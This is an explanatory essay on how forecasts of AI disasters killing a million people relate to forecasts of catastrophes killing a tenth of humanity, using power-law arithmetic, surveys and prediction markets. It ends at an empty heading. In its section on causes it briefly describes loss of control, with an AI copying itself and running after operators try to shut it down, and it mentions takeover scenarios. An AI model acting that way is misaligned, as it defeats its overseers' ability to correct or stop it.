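# AI disasters that kill a million people and AI catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity: how their probabilities are related

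## The two sizes of disaster and the arithmetic between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to disasters of many sizes, from a software error that kills one hospital patient to the death of everyone alive. Forecasters who estimate the risk often ask about one of two sizes. A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive at its start die within five years. In 2026, with a world population of about 8.3 billion, that would be more than about 830 million deaths. A mid-sized disaster, which some sources call a sub-catastrophe, kills at least one million people but fewer than 10% of humanity.

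Any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people, also kills at least a million, so the larger disaster can't be more probable than the smaller one. Researchers disagree about how else the two probabilities are related. If large AI disasters are small ones that kept growing, the frequency of small ones is evidence about large ones. But if the two have separate causes, a long run of mid-sized disasters, or a long period without any, is weak evidence about the worst case.

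### Where the thresholds come from

The 10% line comes from forecasting questions. In October 2018, a series on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, defined a catastrophe as a fall in the human population of at least 10% within five years. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary by the creator of the series, adds a "near extinction" level, defined as a fall that reaches 95% within 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute used almost the same 10% line in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 forecasters. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the threshold as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the journal article on the tournament's results. The survey behind the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*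 (2026) kept the threshold and counted deaths among people alive at the start of the five years. These definitions differ slightly, since births offset deaths in a population count but not in a death count.

Surveys have used one million deaths as a threshold for longer. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) asked participants at an Oxford conference how likely "superintelligent AI" was to kill at least one million people, at least one billion, or everyone before 2100. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a public track record, asked its members about more than one million direct deaths in any single year of the next ten. A disaster that killed 600,000 people a year for three years would not meet that threshold, even though it would kill 1.8 million in total.

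*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 272 experts who saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Its "catastrophic" level also starts at one million deaths, but a financial loss above $100 billion qualifies too, as does civilization-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. MIT FutureTech's published scoring rubric puts more than a million deaths and an existential threat to humanity in the same top level. An expert who chose that level might have had either in mind, or a harm with no deaths at all, so the study's percentages are not probabilities of a million deaths.

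The word "catastrophe" is used for events of very different sizes. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on human extinction, notes that global catastrophic risks have no single precise definition. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, counted an event with ten million deaths or $10 trillion of damage as a global catastrophe. A model liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, sets the threshold for "catastrophic harm" at one hundred deaths.

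One million people is about 0.012% of humanity. A global catastrophe, which kills a tenth of humanity, would kill about 830 times as many. The same ratio separates 1,200 deaths from a million. A million deaths is still a high threshold, since the Rwandan genocide killed about 800,000 people in a hundred days, as one Samotsvety forecaster pointed out. Another forecaster put the two world wars at between ten million and a hundred million deaths, so both fall between the two thresholds.

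### Power laws and the tail exponent

An exceedance probability is the probability that an event kills at least a given number of people. It cannot increase as that number rises, and the dispute is about how fast it falls.

For many quantities, probability falls very fast as size moves away from the average. Almost no adult is twice or half the average height. Other quantities have no typical size. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the example of American towns, whose average population in the 2000 census was 8,226. That average is nearly useless because a large share of Americans live in cities hundreds or thousands of times bigger.

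A power law is the simplest description of such quantities. It makes the exceedance probability fall as a fixed power of size:

P(deaths ≥ x) ∝ x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent. A tenfold increase in the death toll divides the probability of an event at least that large by 10^α, whatever the starting toll. With α = 1, a thousand events of at least a million deaths would include about a hundred of at least ten million and ten of at least a hundred million. With α = 0.5, about a third of the events remain after each tenfold step. A small α therefore means that very large events are relatively common. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −α, usually only above some minimum size, because few real quantities follow a power law down to the smallest sizes.

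Published exponents follow two conventions, and confusing them ruins the calculation. Many papers report the exponent of the probability density, which describes how likely an event is to have a size close to x. Clauset and colleagues call this density exponent α, so the exponent in their formula for the exceedance probability, the tail exponent, is α − 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows graphically that the plot of exceedance probabilities is also a straight line, but less steep. A density exponent of 2.5 is therefore a tail exponent of 1.5, and the range of 2 to 3 that Clauset and colleagues call typical is a range of 1 to 2 for the tail exponent. From here on, α means the tail exponent. Mistaking a density exponent of 2 for a tail exponent would put the chance of growth from a million deaths to 830 million at about 1 in 690,000 instead of the correct 1 in 830. If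 a source does not state its convention, a published exponent of 0.5 is almost certainly a tail exponent, because a density exponent of 1 or less is impossible unless the distribution has an upper limit.

### From one million deaths to 830 million

Suppose an AI disaster has killed at least a million people. If death tolls above that size follow a power law, the probability of a toll of at least x is proportional to x^(−α). The chance that this disaster kills at least 830 million people, about a tenth of humanity, is the probability of a toll that large divided by the probability of a toll of at least a million, which equals 830^(−α).

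The calculation can also be run backwards, from the probability of a global catastrophe to the expected number of events that kill at least a million people. Let N be that expected number over some period. The expected number of global catastrophes in the same period is N × 830^(−α). If the events arrive independently, the chance of at least one global catastrophe is 1 − e^(−N × 830^(−α)), and setting this to 5% gives N ≈ 0.051 × 830^α. Five percent is a realistic figure to try because the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave that probability for an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050, assuming rapid AI progress.

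| Tail exponent α | Chance that an event of at least 1 million deaths reaches 830 million | Expected events of at least 1 million deaths if a global catastrophe has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.12% | 43 |
| 1.6 | 0.002% | 2,400 |

I would not read the right-hand column as a forecast.

This arithmetic is a consistency check. Forty-three disasters of a million deaths by 2050 would mean one about every seven months, and 2,400 would mean about two a week. Almost nobody expects either rate, so anyone who accepts the 5% chance of a global catastrophe must believe either that α is well below 1 or that AI disasters don't follow a single power law. If someone is confident that α = 1 and expects one or two mid-sized disasters, they should put the chance of a global catastrophe at a fraction of one percent.

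The independence assumption is questionable, since a first disaster might provoke defences against the next one, or weaken the world and make the next one worse. But this assumption affects the table much less than α does. Moving α from 0.5 to 1 changes the answer by a factor of 29.

A pair of forecasts also implies an exponent. If someone gives 10% to an event that kills at least a million people and 1% to a global catastrophe, α is about 0.35. Giving both the same probability implies α = 0, which means that every AI disaster that kills a million people will become a global catastrophe.

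### Curves that are not power laws

Clauset and colleagues caution that data can at most be consistent with a power law. They tested 24 data sets that other researchers had linked to power laws and ruled out a power law for some of them.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. Over a limited range it can look much like a power law, but on logarithmic axes it bends downward, and the bend matters more at higher death tolls. In an invented example, the median event kills 1,000 people and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so about 0.13% of events kill at least a million. Under a power law through those same two points, about 1 in 300 of the events that kill at least a million would kill at least 830 million, compared with about 1 in 800,000 under the lognormal. Records of events that killed up to a million people may not contain enough large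 cases to tell the two curves apart, yet the estimated probability of at least 830 million deaths depends almost entirely on which curve is right.

Truncation makes the probability fall faster near an upper limit. A pure power law has no such limit, and at α = 0.2 it puts about 16% of million-death events above 8.3 billion deaths, which is more people than exist. One way to correct this is to cut the distribution off at the world population and rescale the rest. The 26% in the table then drops to about 12% and the 3.5% to 2.4%, while the 0.12% hardly changes. Another is to treat every event above the limit as the death of everyone, which leaves the 26% unchanged. Clauset and colleagues list a more gradual version, in which an exponential factor makes the power law fall increasingly fast.

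A mixture combines two or more kinds of event that differ in cause and severity. The best-known version comes from Sornette (2009), who argued in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* that some extreme events, which he called dragon-kings, are outliers even by the standards of a power law and come from mechanisms that are not apparent in smaller events. The "king" refers to royal fortunes, which can lie far beyond the curve that fits the wealth of the king's subjects (*Prediction*, 2010), and the "dragon" to an animal outside the normal animal kingdom. In the usual power-law picture, by contrast, a major catastrophe is just a small event that did not stop growing (*Dragon-kings*, 2012). Sornette reported examples in city sizes, financial losses, epileptic seizures and earthquakes, among others, but *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013)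 describes the evidence as inconclusive in several cases and the existence of dragon-kings among earthquakes as still under debate.

Mid-sized disasters are weaker evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe if some catastrophes arise from a separate process. Suppose that ordinary AI disasters follow a power law with α = 1, that we expect one with at least a million deaths this century, and that there is a separate 5% chance of an AI takeover that kills most of humanity. The total chance of a global catastrophe is then about 5.1%. Doubling the expected number of ordinary disasters raises it only to 5.2%.

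Two probabilities are not enough to detect a mixture. An observer who knew only the expected numbers of events above one million and above 830 million deaths in this example would calculate α ≈ 0.45 and have no reason to doubt it, because a straight line fits any two points. A third threshold would help. The fitted line predicts 0.23 events above 30 million deaths, while the mixture predicts only 0.08 because it contains few events of intermediate size.

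### What "caused by AI" can mean

This arithmetic works only if the same kinds of event count at both thresholds, and forecasters disagree about which kinds count. An AI system can be the agent of a disaster, when its actions kill people without anyone directing it to. It can be a tool, as when a terrorist uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen. It can also be a contributing factor, as when faulty AI analysis pushes a government toward a war it might have started anyway.

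Forecasting questions have different rules for which disasters count as caused by AI. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, a small prediction market, counts only actions that the system's operators did not expect and could not reasonably have predicted, so deaths from a risk they knew of and ignored do not count. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* has a looser rule. The incident must follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it must not have been going to happen without the AI. Lawyers call this second condition a but-for test. It is easy to apply to a crash but hard to apply to a war, because nobody can rerun the crisis without the software.

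*The curve of AI death*, a post by another creator of Manifold markets, considers a harder case, in which a laboratory uses AI to design a pathogen that escapes and kills more than ten million people. The post treats whether this is an AI disaster as a matter of degree. The epidemic is less of an AI disaster if the laboratory's staff clearly blundered or the laboratory had a poor safety record, and more of one if the AI's contribution explains why the pathogen is so infectious or deadly.

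Samotsvety let a single event count in several categories. An AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war, for example, would count under AI, biological weapons and war. This rule is sensible, but it means the categories cannot be added together. Even with the rule, one of the group's forecasters assumed that AI-powered wars counted as AI disasters, while another was unsure whether wars caused by AI did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the same disagreement affected how much of the total catastrophic risk respondents assigned to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial separate risks.

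The choice of rule affects α as well as the totals. A broad rule includes wars and epidemics, so α partly reflects the curve their death tolls follow. If a forecaster applies a broad rule to the million-death question and a narrow one to the 10% question, the two probabilities will be too far apart and the implied α will be too large.

### Loss of control, misuse and accident

Causes need separate names too, because arguments that small and large disasters have different origins are usually about loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them. Misuse is deliberate harm by people who use an AI system as a tool. In an accident, nobody intends the harm, but the people in charge can still switch the system off or correct it once they understand what is happening. An AI controller that blacks out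 a power grid through a programming error has caused an accident. If it copies itself elsewhere and keeps running after its operators try to shut it down, they have lost control of it.

The main classifications of AI risk differ slightly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), competitive races (structural), organizational accidents (accidental) and "rogue AIs" (internal). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treats accidents as making all three worse. Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, differs from loss of control because a misaligned system can be repaired if its operators can still turn it off.

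A real event may fit more than one of these categories. Hendrycks and colleagues list the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as a form of malicious use, but such a release would begin as misuse and end as loss of control. They also describe automated warfare in which an accident escalates before any human can intervene. The commanders would lose control because they built a system that acts faster than they can, not because it resists them. Saeri and colleagues separate AI-enabled weapons from dangerous AI capabilities in general, but concede that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

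## What forecasters say about AI disasters of each size

The most useful forecasts for comparing sizes come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, because its members gave probabilities for both a fairly small AI disaster and a global catastrophe in the same survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. For the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also questioned members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

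### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The smaller disaster in the survey was an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%.

Experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035, and a one in four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Both can cause huge financial losses without killing anyone, so some of the 62% probably reflects events that would kill no one.

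Metaculus users gave much higher probabilities in October 2025. They gave 80% to an AI malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, and 40% to one that causes at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The 80% is easy to reconcile with the panel's forecast, since a billion dollars is a low threshold. The 40% is not easy to reconcile, because it is about two and a half times the probability that the panel's experts gave to an easier question over almost the same period. Both of the Metaculus question's thresholds are higher than the panel's, and its rules are strict. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a forum post that compares such forecasts, the AI must behave unexpectedly, and disasters that humans ordered or negligently allowed do not count. The post gives an earlier Metaculus forecast of 25% for the same question.

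### A million deaths

Forecasts for a million deaths are scarcer and messier. Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to divide 100 points among five levels of severity for each of 24 AI risks. Assuming organizations and governments go on as they are, the experts put an average of more than 10% on the most severe level within five years for 18 of the risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming "pragmatic" safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

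A million deaths is only one way to reach that top level, and the results suggest that many experts had another in mind. Even with safeguards, the estimates stayed at 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment. AI-driven unemployment seems unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, but it could plausibly cost $100 billion. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached, which made answers based on harms other than deaths more likely.

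Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability, since they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. If each risk had an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85%. But the risks overlap, and one AI-assisted attack could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition between developers. The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, and people who specialize in a danger may be unusually worried by it.

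In its October 2024 forecast, which covers only deaths, Samotsvety put the chance that AI kills more than a million people in any one of the next ten years at 10%, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic. The six individual answers for AI were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low answers more weight than a simple average does. The simple average is 17%.

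The forecaster who gave 40% estimated about a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million AI-caused deaths if it arrived, and a 20% chance if it did not. The scenario with superintelligence contributes 28 percentage points to the total, and the scenario without it contributes 12. Those 12 points, which come from things like AI-powered war and misuse, already exceed the group's overall figure of 10%. Another forecaster admitted to drifting between 0.2% and 20%. Because the estimates vary so widely, the 10% is better read as a midpoint between people who disagree than as a shared estimate.

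### A tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel two scenarios in which to forecast a global catastrophe. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
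|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarizes the difference as fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, the AI share was about 30%.

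These numbers are close to what a different group of experts said four years earlier. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave an AI catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The superforecasters' figures were much lower, at 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13%. The tournament also asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The experts gave that a 3% chance by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.38%, so both groups thought that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction.

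Nobody can score those answers yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. That removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower numbers, though accuracy on three-year questions may not carry over to questions about 2100. The participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes later progress on AI benchmarks as faster than expected.

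The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a collaboration among 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Argument had not closed the gap between them either, at least before they worked together. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group put it at 0.12%, a difference of more than a hundredfold.

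Metaculus users are near the worried end of the range. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall from any cause within a five-year period, and in August 2025 the community's answer was 35%. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) gave a 30% chance that such a catastrophe would be due to an AI failure. Multiplying the two gives about a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100. But users disagreed widely about the second figure, with the middle half of individual answers running from 10% to 67%, so they would disagree widely about the product too. Users also expected any AI catastrophe to come early. In December 2024, the median date in Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019) was June 2036, which would put half of the 10%, or about 5%, before then. The panel's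 experts, even assuming rapid progress, gave 5% for the whole period to 2050.

Forecasts about the most extreme AI disasters are unstable. In December 2024, the forecast in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) was a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would kill at least 95% of humanity. By August 2025, it had fallen to 22%.

### Market prices that contradict one another

Manifold has markets at many death tolls, partly because of a user called Scrooge McDuck. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* argued that prices on human extinction mean little, because anyone who bets on extinction and is right will be dead before they can collect. A market on ten thousand deaths doesn't have this problem, so the user opened a series of markets at rising death tolls, hoping the prices would show how the probability changes with the number of deaths.

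*Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared play-money prediction markets whose prices implied a 56% chance of an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and a 55% chance of one with at least 1,000. These prices are inconsistent, because any disaster with at least 10,000 deaths also has at least 1,000. Each of the two markets had fewer than 15 traders, who could win only a little play money by correcting the error. In a busy market, someone would have bought the cheaper contract and sold the more expensive one until the prices were consistent.

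Markets that were not designed to be consistent with each other also produce contradictions. In April 2025, Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* stood at 18%, with nine traders. In February 2026, the Manifold market on rogue AI stood at only 15% for a million deaths by 2040, with eight traders. The rules explain part of the difference. The first market counts AI actions that most smart people would call malicious, reckless or poorly judged, while the second excludes any danger that the operators knew about and ignored.

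Differences in the rules also explain a much bigger gap. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found a market price of 32% for an event before 2030 with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage "directly attributable to AI". The rogue AI market had 3% for a million deaths by 2030. The first figure is about ten times higher because that question also counts events that meet only the damage threshold and events in which people misuse AI.

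Prediction market prices for the worst cases don't follow any rule. In March 2025, a Manifold market gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 5% of humans before 2030. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* recorded two markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by the same date. One, created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for predicting extinction, gave 13%, and a similar one by another user gave 5%. Yudkowsky's market closes early and returns everyone's stake, so its traders are betting on how the price will move, not on whether humanity survives. The post suggests that his market may also attract people who share his views.

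Metaculus has no stakes to distort its forecasts, but its community forecasts can contradict each other even if each user is consistent. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* notes that this can happen because different users answer different questions on the same topic.

A single market with several outcomes avoids most of this, because the same traders and rules cover every size. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* was about the largest harm that AI would cause within any three days by 2027, and counted a thousand deaths as equal to a billion dollars. In December 2025, the prices were 5% each for 1,000 to 10,000 deaths, 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, and more than 100,000 deaths. Those prices imply a tail exponent of about 0.25. But the market had only three traders, and the equal prices probably mean that nobody had thought hard about them.

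### The exponent that the panel's forecasts imply

The expert panel's answers allow a better calculation. With the same conversion from probabilities to expected numbers of events as before, the 62% chance of a smaller disaster by 2050 becomes −ln(1 − 0.62), or 0.97 events, and the 5% chance of a global catastrophe under rapid progress becomes 0.051. The smaller disaster is therefore about 19 times as frequent. The death toll, meanwhile, rises from 50 to 830 million, a factor of 16.6 million. If one power law connects the two points:

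α = ln(0.97 / 0.051) / ln(830,000,000 / 50) ≈ 2.94 / 16.6 ≈ 0.18

Under slow progress, the expected number of global catastrophes is 0.010, the smaller disaster is about 96 times as frequent, and α is about 0.27.

These curves are very flat. With α = 0.18, two-thirds of disasters that reach a given death toll also reach one ten times as high. The panel's shorter-term answers give similar results. They put the smaller disaster at 16% by 2031 and a global catastrophe by 2030 at 1% under rapid progress and 0.08% under slow progress, which implies an α of about 0.17 and 0.32 respectively. For superforecasters, combining their 70% in 2026 with the tournament's 0.73% in 2022 gives a rough α of 0.31.

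This result is uncertain because the calculation treats a question about deaths or dollars as if it were only about deaths. If purely financial disasters account for part of the 62%, and the chance of an event with at least 50 deaths is really 40%, α falls to 0.14 under rapid progress, because there are fewer small disasters for each large one. Another approach is to convert the dollars into deaths. One of the Manifold markets in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* counts each death as $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to 10,000 deaths. If all the disasters behind the 62% were at least that bad, α would rise to 0.26.

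The two Metaculus questions on AI malfunctions have the same problem. The death threshold is ten times higher in the second question than in the first (1,000 rather than 100), but the damage threshold is 200 times higher. The forecasts of 80% and 40% imply an α of 0.50 if the forecasters were thinking about deaths and 0.22 if they were thinking about damage.

Combining the Delphi study with the tournament would be even worse. The Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and the tournament experts' 0.35% for a global catastrophe, both by 2030, imply an α of about 0.63 between a million deaths and 830 million. Much of the apparent extra steepness could come from the Delphi study's easier threshold, which adds financial and political disasters to the estimate for a million deaths but nothing to the estimate for 830 million.

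Another weakness is that the panel forecast the catastrophe separately under rapid and slow progress, but made only one forecast for the smaller disaster, which assumed neither. An expert who expects rapid progress to make the catastrophe five times as likely would presumably also raise the 62% chance of the smaller disaster. If that chance were 95% under rapid progress and 40% under slow, both curves would have an α of about 0.24, and the apparent difference between the scenarios would disappear.

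Averaging the scenarios would help, but their weights are uncertain. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress by 2030 and 28% to slow progress, which leaves about half for something in between. If that middle case carries a 3% risk of catastrophe by 2050, the overall risk is 2.9% and α is 0.21. However, titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread the long question behind those weights, and the panel's organizers then corrected how their report described it.

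A 62% chance of at least one event converts to 0.97 expected events only if the rate is known. Someone who thinks AI will either be quite safe and cause no such disaster, or be dangerous enough to cause dozens, could also answer 62%, but would expect far more than 0.97 events.

| Assumption about the smaller disaster | α, rapid progress | α, slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| 62% chance of at least 50 deaths | 0.18 | 0.27 |
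| 40% chance, with purely financial disasters removed | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 62% chance, but of at least 10,000 deaths | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 95% chance under rapid progress, 40% under slow | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Ten events expected by 2050 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

Every α in the table is below 0.5. For α to reach 0.5 under rapid progress, experts would have to expect about 200 disasters of at least 50 deaths by 2050, and for it to reach 1, about 850,000. The curve stays flat because the two thresholds are so far apart. Even if the 5% chance of catastrophe were divided by 167, the ratio between the concerned and skeptical groups' forecasts in the adversarial collaboration, α would still be just under 0.5.

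Even after these adjustments, the 62% and the 5% are medians of separate questions, and the expert in the middle on one may be far from the middle on the other. The right method is to calculate an exponent for each respondent and take the median of those. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for AI's share of total risk, calculating each person's ratio before taking the median. Using this method for the exponent could matter a lot, since a panel of people who expect frequent small accidents and people who fear takeover might include nobody who believes in the flat curve.

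### What a curve this flat could mean

Taken literally, α = 0.18 means that one in 19 AI disasters that kill at least 50 people will kill a tenth of humanity. It also means a 15% chance by 2050 of an AI disaster with at least a million deaths, about 30% of which would become global catastrophes. Some forecasters may believe in a tail this heavy. But if there is a single curve, it must bend downward sharply somewhere above 830 million deaths. A straight line with no ceiling would put two-thirds of global catastrophes above 8.3 billion deaths, which would mean they kill everyone. The tournament's experts put extinction at only a quarter of their catastrophe risk by 2100, and its superforecasters put it at less than a fifth.

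It seems more likely that many respondents had two kinds of event in mind, a failed power grid or a cyberattack for the smaller disaster and superintelligent AI or an engineered plague for the global catastrophe. If ordinary AI disasters followed a power law with α = 1, starting from the panel's 0.97 expected events with 50 deaths, the chance that one of them kills a million people by 2050 would be about 1 in 20,000. Almost all of the 5% would then come from the second kind of event, and the low exponent would not describe the actual distribution of either kind.

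Forecasts for a million deaths should help to separate these possibilities. If nearly all million-death disasters are also global catastrophes, the two should have about the same probability, around 5% by 2050 under rapid progress. The single flat curve instead gives a million deaths 15%. The closest available test is Samotsvety's forecast of 10% for the decade to 2034. On the flat curve, the panel's answers imply about 6% by 2035 under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. Samotsvety's figure is higher than both, which counts against the view that AI disasters would be either small accidents or takeovers, with nothing in between. It fits better with the forecaster who put a 20% chance on a million deaths from AI-powered war or misuse even if superintelligence never arrives. The evidence is weak, though, because the six answers were far apart and the group was unsure about wars.

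The remaining possibility is that forecasters never meant their answers to be compared. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely but worth worrying about tend to write down 1% or 5%, and few will have checked what that implies about disasters a thousand or a million times smaller. The 56% and 55% on Manifold show that a one-point difference is enough to make a larger disaster look more likely than a smaller one. A survey could settle much of this by asking the same people about deaths alone, in one scenario, at thresholds of 50, 10,000, a million, 30 million and 830 million. Respondents who believe in separate kinds of event would give nearly the same probability for the last three thresholds, while those who believe in one heavy tail would give noticeably lower probabilities as the death toll rose.

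## The view that small and large disasters lie on one curve

The case for a single curve is based on the record of other hazards. Small earthquakes, plagues, wars and financial crashes are far more common than large ones, and the large ones usually start small, as when an epidemic kills dozens of people before it kills millions. Someone can apply this pattern to AI without knowing how an AI catastrophe would happen, because the argument relies only on the fact that smaller disasters have usually far outnumbered catastrophes.

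*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 catastrophes since 1500. Among those that reduced the population by at least 1%, frequency is inversely proportional to severity (α = 1). Losses of 1% happen about twice a century and losses of 10% about once in five centuries. But losses of 0.1% happen about 0.08 times a year, rather than the 0.2 that α = 1 would predict, so α is only about 0.6 between 0.1% and 1%.

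Anyone who accepts one curve and also gives a high probability to a global catastrophe must expect mid-sized disasters, most of them before the global one. Under a power law, an event that kills at least a million people has an 830^(−α) chance of being a global catastrophe. If the events arrive in random order, an average of 830^α − 1 mid-sized disasters will come before the first global one. This average is about 3 if α = 0.2, 55 if α = 0.6 and 829 if α = 1. Growing AI capabilities would make the smaller disasters even more likely to come first, because early systems are less able to kill a tenth of humanity.

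*Probability of AI-caused disaster* predicts this kind of gradual rise, in which people steal, leak or openly release AI models, and careless or malicious users cause larger incidents as the models improve. But it adds that strict rules on security and release might prevent any notable incident until an AI system is capable enough to get around them, in which case the first disaster could be a large one.

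### Scrooge McDuck's markets

Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who opened markets at rising death tolls, treats the power law as the default unless arguments about AI justify departing from it. In *The curve of AI death*, McDuck describes the opposing picture as a few deaths in self-driving cars and some losses to hackers, followed within a few years by a nanotechnology strike that kills eight billion people in the same second. McDuck doubts that anyone knows enough to move so far from the default based on "pre-paradigmatic thought experiments", but allows that the AI curve may be "spikier" than usual because events could start happening much faster.

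Even a power law with α = 0.1 fits this default, and with that exponent about half of million-death disasters would become global catastrophes. The historical analogy is persuasive only if AI disasters have an exponent similar to those of other hazards, and McDuck doesn't argue for a particular value.

The markets were meant to supply one, and McDuck compares them to the bond market's yield curve, which shows interest rates at many maturities. McDuck rejects the idea that existing financial markets already measure AI risk. As McDuck recalls, the economist Tyler Cowen has questioned the sincerity of people who predict doom but don't borrow heavily. McDuck replies that such borrowing would be a bad bet even for someone who expects disaster soon.

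So far the prices have not given a usable slope. The play-money prices of 55% for 1,000 deaths and 56% for 10,000 imply an α of about zero. The market on 100,000 deaths before 2029 had more traders (28) and was priced below 32%, which implies an α of at least 0.33 over the next tenfold step. Even in busy markets, prices would reflect only what traders believe about the curve. If no AI disaster happens before the deadline, every market in the series will resolve the same way, so the outcomes won't show which slope was right.

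McDuck's reason for avoiding extinction markets does not apply to markets on global catastrophe. If an event killed just over 10% of humanity, someone who had bet on it would have nearly a 90% chance of surviving, and could collect if Manifold survived too. A series of markets with thresholds from 1,000 to 830 million deaths would cover the whole disputed range.

### Grilo's challenge to Dickens

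Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risk on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the single curve to challenge rough guesses by Michael Dickens, another writer there. Dickens's guesses included a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied the two to get a 6% chance of extinction within the decade.

Grilo then borrowed an exponent of 1.60 from research on war deaths. With that exponent, the chance that a disaster grows to at least ten times its size is 10^(−1.60), or 2.51%. Extinction is ten times as large as the loss of 10% of the population. If only 2.51% of the disasters that kill a tenth of humanity go on to kill everyone, a 6% chance of extinction implies

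0.06 / 0.0251 ≈ 2.39

for a population loss of at least 10%. Grilo called this impossibly high.

It is impossible as a probability, since no probability exceeds 1. But the division makes sense for expected numbers of events, which have no such limit. If people should expect 0.06 extinctions in a decade, and one in 40 disasters of at least 10% becomes an extinction, they should expect 2.39 of those disasters. When events arrive independently, an expected number of 2.39 means a 91% chance of at least one. (Turning the 6% into an expected number first, as the earlier calculations did, would raise these results by about 3%.)

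Dickens could not accept that result either. Grilo's 2.39 implies a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity about every four years, but Dickens put the chance of a non-extinction AI catastrophe on that scale within ten years at around 1 in 1,000. Dickens instead rejected the power law, believing that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one.

### Where the 1.60 comes from

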